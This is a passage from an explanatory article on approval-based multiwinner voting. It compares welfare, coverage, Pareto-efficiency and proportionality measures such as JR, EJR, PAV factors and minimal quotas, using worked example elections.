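| AV | 1 | 0.940 |

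Without a completion, equal shares had the lowest coverage of all the rules tested on these votes because it left part of the budget unspent. Completion by perturbation raised its welfare by 18 percentage points, even though that method has one of the weakest welfare guarantees.

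## Objections to the two optima, and other measures (2020–2026)

A committee can reach both maxima and still serve half of the voters badly. Suppose 100 voters fill six seats. Fifty approve x1 to x5, and the other fifty approve y1, y2 and y3. Every candidate has 50 approvals, so every committee of six has a welfare of 300. Every committee also includes at least three xs and at least one y, so it covers all 100 voters. Every committee therefore has a utilitarian ratio and a representation ratio of 1.

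A committee with three xs and three ys gives every voter three approved members, while a committee with five xs and one y gives half of the voters five and the other half one. The uneven committee is worse because it violates EJR, since the voters with only one approved member make up three quotas and agree on three candidates. Both committees have the same welfare because welfare doesn't depend on which voters get the approvals, and the same coverage because coverage counts only whether a voter has at least one approved member.

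### When the third member adds less than the first

Welfare is a sum of utilities only if a voter's utility grows by one with each approved member. Lackner and Skowron call this the main assumption behind their method and mention alternatives, such as utility that grows more slowly with each additional approved member.

In the extreme case, a voter's utility is 1 if the committee includes anyone they approve and 0 otherwise. Total utility then equals coverage, so CC maximises welfare and the representation ratio becomes the utilitarian ratio. More generally, if a voter's u-th approved member adds the u-th weight in some list to their utility, the Thiele method with those weights maximises total utility. For example, PAV maximises welfare if the second member contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on.

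The table shows how this changes the results of the 55-voter election. Each figure is the committee's total utility divided by the highest possible total.

| Value of a voter's first, second and third member | {c1, c2, c3}, elected by AV | {c1, c4, c7}, elected by CC | {c1, c2, c4}, the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.91 |

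Lackner and Skowron reply that AV and CC can be seen as two ways of combining the same utilities, rather than two theories of what a voter gains. One can also defend the pair of ratios without settling that question, because the first and last rows represent the two extremes of diminishing utility. The compromise does well in all three rows.

This defence fails in the election with the xs and ys. Suppose a voter's utility grows by one for each of the first three members they approve of and then stops growing. The even committee has a total utility of 300 and the uneven one has 200, so the uneven committee's ratio is only 2/3, although it is 1 at both extremes. A committee of maximum coverage always has a ratio of at least 1/3 under this utility, because it gives every covered voter at least 1, and no committee can cover more voters or give any voter more than 3.

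Voters may also care about keeping out the candidates they did not approve. In the 55-voter election there are nine candidates, and each voter approves three. A voter who approves u of the three committee members agrees with the result on 3 + 2u candidates, which are the approved candidates who win and the unapproved ones who lose. AV still maximises the total, with 345 agreements against 275 for CC's committee. CC's ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.80 because every committee has at least 165 agreements, so the ratio depends on the choice of zero point, as it does for random committees.

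### Candidates of unequal quality

If only approvals count, two candidates with the same supporters are interchangeable, but one may be far more competent or more likely to complete a project. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (Boehmer, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate a quality score between 0 and 1 from outside the election, for example from a technical review. A voter's utility is the total quality of the committee members the voter approves.

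JR does not depend on candidates' quality, so a group that agrees on an excellent candidate may have to accept a poor one. Boehmer and colleagues propose two stricter versions, both of which apply to any group of at least n/k voters who all approve a candidate of quality q.

- **Threshold-JR** requires that someone in the group approve a committee member of quality q or higher.
- **Value-JR** requires that the members approved by anyone in the group have a total quality of at least q, so two members of quality 0.5 can replace one of quality 1.

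Threshold-JR can greatly reduce total utility. Suppose 100 voters fill ten seats, and all of them approve the same ten popular candidates, whose quality is 0.99. The voters also form ten groups of ten, each of which approves one candidate of its own, whose quality is 1. Each group is a full quota that agrees on a candidate of quality 1, so threshold-JR gives every seat to a group's own candidate. Total utility is then 100, while the ten popular candidates would give 990. Threshold-JR thus loses about 90% of the achievable utility over a quality difference of 0.01, and the ratio of the two totals approaches 1/10 as the popular candidates' quality approaches 1.

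Boehmer and colleagues prove that threshold-JR cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the highest welfare, even when all qualities are almost equal. Value-JR causes no loss in the election behind this bound, because the popular candidates already give each group a total quality of 9.9. A value-JR committee with at least h/(8√k) of the highest welfare always exists, where h is the lowest quality of any candidate, and a fast algorithm finds it. The loss under value-JR therefore grows like √k, as it does under ordinary JR.

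The constant 8 makes the bound weak for ordinary committees. If the lowest quality is 0.9, the bound exceeds 1/k only when the committee has at least 80 seats. For 100 seats, it guarantees 1.1% of the highest welfare, compared with a limit of 1% for threshold-JR.

An organiser may also want the highest total quality regardless of who approves the members, as when a funding agency chooses proposals. Even ordinary JR can then sacrifice most of that quality. Suppose ten voters fill ten seats, one voter approves ten candidates of quality 1, and each of the other nine approves a different candidate of quality 0.01. Each voter alone makes up a quota, so JR requires nine seats to go to the low-quality candidates. The committee has a total quality of 1.09 out of a possible 10.

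Boehmer and colleagues limit this loss by requiring larger groups for weaker candidates. A group that agrees on a candidate of quality h needs 1/h quotas to claim a seat, so the nine voters would need 100 quotas each and have no claim. Some committee that meets this weaker requirement always keeps at least 3/4 of the highest total quality. To see where the figure comes from, let groups with a claim fill t seats. The values 1/h for these t members add up to at most k, because there are only k quotas of voters. By the inequality between harmonic and arithmetic means, their total quality is at least t²/k. Suppose the best candidates all have quality 1, so that the other k − t seats add k − t. With a = t/k, the committee has a share of

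- a² + (1 − a)

This equals a + (1 − a)², the expression that gave 3/4 of the maximum coverage under EJR. It is lowest when half the seats go to candidates of quality 0.5.

### The worst-off voter

Coverage counts represented voters but does not measure how well the committee serves them. A more egalitarian measure is the number of committee members that the least satisfied voter approves. Dividing this number by the highest value any committee achieves would give a ratio like the others.

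Lackner and Skowron considered dividing the worst-off voter's number of approved committee members by the highest minimum any committee could achieve, but rejected this measure because almost every rule can score 0. In their election, the number of seats k is even, a large majority approves 2k candidates, and one voter approves k others. With four seats, for example, 999 voters approve eight candidates and one voter approves four others. AV, PAV, Monroe's rule and both Phragmén rules give all four seats to the majority's candidates, so the lone voter has no approved member. Two seats for each group's candidates would give every voter two approved members, so the ratio is 0/2 = 0.

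In such an election, sequential CC and minimax approval voting both elect at least one of the lone voter's candidates, although Lackner and Skowron state that every rule in their article except CC elects only the majority's candidates. Sequential CC gives its second seat to one of the lone voter's candidates because only they have an uncovered supporter. Minimax approval voting elects three of the majority's candidates and one of the lone voter's, because every ballot then differs from the committee on six candidates. But both rules have a ratio of 0 in elections from earlier sections. In the eight-voter election for two seats, sequential CC can leave two voters without a member they approve, although {a, b} covers everybody. In the election where one voter approves 15 of the 20 candidates, minimax approval voting leaves 999 voters without a member they approve, although a mixed committee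 would give every voter at least two.

CC is the exception. If any committee gives every voter at least one member they approve, CC's committee does too, and no voter can have more than k, so CC's ratio is at least 1/k. If no committee covers everyone, as happens when even one ballot is blank, the ratio is 0/0. A measure that gives 0 to AV, PAV and Monroe's rule cannot help choose between them. It also gives one voter enormous weight. In the election with 1,000 voters, giving each side two seats yields a welfare of 2,000 approvals, while giving the majority all four yields 3,996.

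Lackner and Skowron suggest that the representation ratio is already a moderately egalitarian measure. The leximin criterion, in the form they use, first maximises coverage, the number of voters with at least one approved member, then breaks ties by the number with at least two, and so on. The later steps would favour the even split of xs and ys, which gives all 100 voters at least two approved members, over the uneven committee, which gives only fifty voters that many. But leximin only ranks committees and doesn't assign each one a number, so it can't be expressed as a ratio to the maximum.

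### Improvements without losers

Adding up utilities also lets one voter's gain cancel another's loss. In the 55-voter election, moving from the compromise to AV's committee gives thirty voters a third approved member each and leaves twenty others, who had one each, with none. Welfare rises by 10 approvals, but the change is an improvement only if a third member for one voter is worth as much as a first member for another.

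Pareto optimality avoids the comparison because it rules out a committee only if some change would help a voter without hurting anyone. But it is a weak guide to welfare. CC satisfies Lackner and Skowron's Pareto axiom and sequential Phragmén violates it, yet sequential Phragmén has the better welfare guarantee for large committees.

Their example for sequential Phragmén has 36 voters, five candidates and three seats.

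| Candidate | Supporters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | voters 1–20 | 20 |
| c2 | voters 11–28 | 18 |
| c3 | voters 1–10 and 29–36 | 18 |
| c4 | voters 21–36 | 16 |
| c5 | voters 1–19 | 19 |

The supporters of c1 buy the first seat at time 1/20. Voters 21 to 36, who have spent nothing, buy c4 at time 1/16. The supporters of c5 then reach one unit at about 0.103, before those of c2 and c3 at 0.111, so the rule elects {c1, c4, c5}. Replacing this committee with {c1, c2, c3} would give voter 20 two approved members instead of one and leave every other voter with the same number.

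The violation amounts to a single approval, since sequential Phragmén's committee has 55 approvals and {c1, c2, c3} has 56. AV's committee has 57, so sequential Phragmén's utilitarian ratio is 0.96, and its committee covers all 36 voters. CC can have a much lower utilitarian ratio without violating the axiom. In the five-seat election where its ratio is 0.208, its committee is still Pareto optimal, because any change that helps the 100 voters who agree removes some voter's only approved member.

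The axiom is also lenient about ties, so CC satisfies it even though some of its tied committees may not be Pareto optimal. All winning committees under AV and PAV are Pareto optimal. Sequential PAV and sequential CC fail even the lenient axiom.

### How much everyone could gain at once

Peters, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees*, replace this yes-or-no test with a number, the factor by which every voter's utility could rise at the same time. The alternative committee may be fractional, giving each candidate a share of a seat between 0 and 1, with the shares adding up to k. It can be read as a lottery over ordinary committees, where a voter's utility is the expected number of approved members.

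A committee is α-fractionally Pareto optimal if no fractional committee gives every voter at least α times the utility they get from the committee, and some voter more than that. With α = 1, this is fractional Pareto optimality, the subject of *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026). It is stricter than ordinary Pareto optimality, which is coNP-complete to check, but a linear program can check it in polynomial time. AV always satisfies it because no fractional committee has higher total utility than AV's, but PAV can fail it.

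The factor separates two kinds of low welfare that the utilitarian ratio combines. The first occurs in the election with 100 seats, a party of ten and 90 lone voters. The proportional committee there has a utilitarian ratio of 0.19 but is fractionally Pareto optimal, because the party can gain only if a lone voter loses part of their one seat. The second occurs when a rule misses improvements that would help nearly everybody.

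Local-search PAV can return a committee that gives every voter less utility than a fractional committee would. It starts with some committee and swaps one member at a time as long as this raises the PAV score. Suppose there are ten seats, ten w-candidates and eleven a-candidates. For each w-candidate and each pair of a-candidates, one voter approves exactly those three, which makes 550 voters. The committee of all ten w-candidates gives every voter one member. Replacing a w-candidate with an a-candidate takes away the only member of 45 voters and gives 90 others a second member, worth half a point each. The PAV score stays the same, so the search may stop at the ten w-candidates. Giving each a-candidate 10/11 of a seat instead would raise every voter's utility from 1 to 20/11, or about 1.82.

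As the number of seats grows, the factor in elections of this kind approaches 2, and Peters and colleagues prove that local-search PAV never does worse than 2. For PAV itself, the best possible factor is about 1.345, which they round up to 1.346. This number comes from h(z), the average PAV score of a voter whose number of approved members follows a Poisson distribution with mean z.

1. Take any fractional committee and let z be a voter's utility from it. One can draw an ordinary committee at random from these shares so that the expected PAV score is at least the sum of h(z) over all voters.
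2. PAV's committee has the highest PAV score, so its score is at least that sum.
3. Suppose the fractional committee gave every voter at least 1.345 times their utility u under PAV, and some voter more. Since h(1.345u) is at least 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u for every u, the sum of h(z) would exceed the PAV score of PAV's committee, which contradicts step 2.

The factor is the solution of h(z) = 1, the value at which a random number of members is worth as much as one certain member. Peters and colleagues also construct elections in which PAV gives every voter one member while a fractional committee gives every voter almost 1.345, so no better factor is possible.

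Both versions of PAV are weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no other committee is strictly better for every voter. GPT-5 found the proof for local search in October 2025, after the researchers had failed to find a counterexample. The researchers also give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves PAV's factor and satisfies EJR+. It maximises the sum of h(z) over fractional committees, rounds the result to an ordinary committee, and makes swaps that raise the PAV score.

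### No committee with both JR and full efficiency

Pareto optimality and JR are always compatible, because PAV's committee has both properties. However, *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time rule can guarantee both unless P = NP.

The conflict with fractional Pareto optimality is more basic, because some elections have no committee that satisfies both this property and JR. Peters and colleagues had tried several ways to prove that such a committee always exists, but Jin, Liu and Tao found a counterexample shortly before they posted their paper.

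The conflict also applies to lotteries over committees, since in the same election no lottery can be fully efficient ex ante and also satisfy JR ex post. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) uses the usual distinction, in which ex ante properties belong to the lottery as a fractional committee and ex post properties hold in every committee that it may draw. If a fractional committee dominated one of the committees in the draw, replacing that committee with it would improve the whole lottery. An efficient lottery can therefore draw only fractionally Pareto optimal committees, and none of these satisfies JR in that election.

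PAV's result limits the conflict, because some committee always satisfies EJR+ and is within a factor of 1.345 of full efficiency. The smallest factor always compatible with JR therefore lies between 1 and 1.345, and its exact value is an open problem.

### The PAV score as a yardstick

Peters and colleagues also measure a committee by its share of the highest PAV score. Unlike welfare and coverage, this score depends on how approvals are distributed among voters. In the election with five xs and three ys, the even committee has the maximum score of 183.3, and the uneven one scores 164.2, or 90% of the maximum.

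Local-search PAV may reach only about 2/3 of the highest PAV score. In one example, a committee has ten seats and the candidates are ten ws and ten as. For each pair of one w and one a, two voters approve just that pair, and for each a, nine more voters approve only that a, which makes 290 voters. The ten ws cover the 200 voters who approve a pair and score 200. Replacing a w with an a takes away 18 voters' only approved member, gives 18 others a second one, which adds half a point each, and covers nine new voters. The score does not change, so the search can stop. The ten as cover all 290 voters and score 290. The ratio is 0.69, and it approaches 2/3 in larger versions of the example. Neither committee gives anyone more than one approved member, so each committee's welfare, coverage and PAV score are equal. All three ratios are therefore 0.69, and the PAV score adds nothing here to the utilitarian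 and representation ratios.

A high share of the best PAV score also doesn't guarantee fairness. Suppose 100 voters fill ten seats, 90 voters approve the same ten candidates, and the other ten voters approve one other candidate. PAV elects nine of the popular candidates and the other candidate, with a score of 264.6. Electing all ten popular candidates scores 263.6, which is 99.6% of the maximum, but it violates JR because the ten voters make up a full quota. The committee of ws, with only 69%, satisfies EJR+, as every result of the local search does. A rule's proportionality therefore has to be tested separately from how well the rule approximates the PAV score.

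### How many members a large group gets

Skowron ranks rules by their proportionality degree. This is the highest average number of approved committee members that a rule guarantees to the voters in any group that contains at least ℓ quotas and agrees on at least ℓ candidates. Ideally the average would be ℓ, but no rule can guarantee more than ℓ − 1.

| Rule | Proportionality degree | A group of ten quotas | Order of the utilitarian guarantee |
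|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | ℓ − 1 | 9 | 1/√k |
| Sequential PAV, up to 200 seats | about 0.7ℓ − 1 | about 6 | 1/√k |
| Sequential Phragmén | about (ℓ − 1)/2 | about 4.5 | 1/√k |
| Phragmén's maximal rule | 1 | 1 | 1/k |

Phragmén's maximal rule minimises only the largest payment by any voter. The degree distinguishes the first three rules, although their welfare guarantees are of the same order.

It also differs from EJR, which requires only that one voter in the group approve ℓ members. If every voter in a group of ten quotas approves nine members, the committee violates EJR, yet the group has the best average that any rule can guarantee. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization*, keep the original axioms but count how many voters in each group are represented. If a group of ten voters deserves one seat, JR is satisfied when one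 of them approves a member, but the group's count is one in that case and ten if they all do. Coverage also rises with each represented voter, but it does not show which groups the unrepresented voters belong to.

Skowron uses the degree to study how much welfare a committee loses by being proportional. In one example, 60 voters approve one set of ten candidates, 30 approve a second set and ten approve a third, and there are ten seats. A proportional committee has six members from the first set, three from the second and one from the third. The table compares Thiele methods whose weights fall at different rates.

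| Weight of a voter's u-th member | Seats for the three groups | Utilitarian ratio | Order of the utilitarian guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AV) | 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/√u | 8, 2, 0 | 0.90 | k^(−1/3) |
| 1/u (PAV) | 6, 3, 1 | 0.77 | k^(−1/2) |
| 1/u² | 5, 3, 2 | 0.68 | k^(−2/3) |

An election with one party and many lone voters explains the pattern in the last column. Suppose the weights are 1/u^p and the party has s voters. The party wins seats until its next seat would add less to the score than a lone voter's seat, which happens at about s^(1/p) seats. The party's seats then contribute about s^(1/p)/k of the highest welfare, and the lone voters' seats contribute about 1/s. The worst party size again makes these two shares equal. It is about k^(p/(1 + p)), which gives a ratio of the order of k^(−p/(1 + p)).

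Slowly falling weights keep welfare high by giving large groups more than their proportional share. With weights of 1/√u, a group with twice as many voters wins about four times as many seats, and the smallest group gets none, although its ten voters make up a full quota. With 1/u², this smallest group gets two seats, twice its share, and welfare falls below PAV's. The utilitarian ratio falls with each row of the table, and PAV, in the third row, is the only one of the four methods that gives each group its exact share.

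### The smallest quota that a committee can satisfy

Both JR and the proportionality degree use a fixed quota of n/k voters, so a group that falls one voter short has no claim. *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker and Frank, 2025) gives an example with ten voters and two seats. The quota is five, so one committee satisfies JR even though it leaves out two groups of four voters that each agree on a candidate. Another committee would represent both groups.

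Becker and Frank therefore multiply the quota by a factor α and look for the smallest α that a committee can satisfy in the election at hand. Under α-JR, any group of at least α·n/k voters who share an approved candidate must include somebody with an approved member. A committee's value is easy to compute by dividing the size of the largest group of left-out voters who share an approved candidate by n/k. With two left-out groups of four and a quota of five, the value is 0.8. α-EJR scales the quota for larger groups in the same way. In the election with xs and ys, the uneven committee has an α of 1.5 for EJR, because the fifty voters with one approved member are 1.5 times the two quotas that would entitle them to two. The even committee has an α of 0.75.

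The best achievable α depends on the ballots. Suppose there are three seats, 75 voters approve the same three candidates and 25 voters approve one other. Any committee with a member from each side covers everybody and has an α of 0 for JR. For EJR, the best value is 0.75. If the 25 voters get no seat, α is 0.75 because they make up 0.75 of a quota. Giving them a seat leaves α at 0.75, because the 75 voters make up 0.75 of the three quotas that would entitle them to all three seats. Some committee always satisfies EJR+ for every α above k/(k + 1), and this example shows that no lower limit works in general. In Becker and Frank's experiments on synthetic elections, much smaller values were usually achievable.

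In their main example, this measure conflicts with the two ratios. A company with four locations of five people each elects a committee of three. Each location has a manager, a salesperson, an engineer and two working students. Everyone approves their location's representative. The students approve no one else, but the four people in each of the other three roles also approve a representative for their role.

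| Committee | Welfare | Coverage | Largest left-out group that shares a candidate | α for JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three location representatives | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Three role representatives | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0.30 |

AV, CC and PAV all elect three location representatives, who reach both maxima. Becker and Frank prefer the role representatives, because the location representatives leave an entire location unrepresented. The location representatives have the higher representation ratio because they leave out five voters, while the role representatives leave out eight. The ratio does not depend on whether the left-out voters have anything in common.

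One can also question their choice because the eight people the role representatives leave out are all the working students in the company. They share an interest that no candidate stands for, so no approval ballot records it and α treats them as four separate pairs.

All the commonly studied rules can have an α that exceeds the best achievable one by k²/(k + 1)², which is 0.56 for three seats and 0.83 for ten. On synthetic elections, their average gap was smaller. Finding the best achievable α is NP-hard even for JR, so Becker and Frank compute it with an integer linear program. They also give polynomial-time algorithms for JR when the voters can be ordered so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive, or the candidates can be ordered so that each voter approves consecutive candidates.
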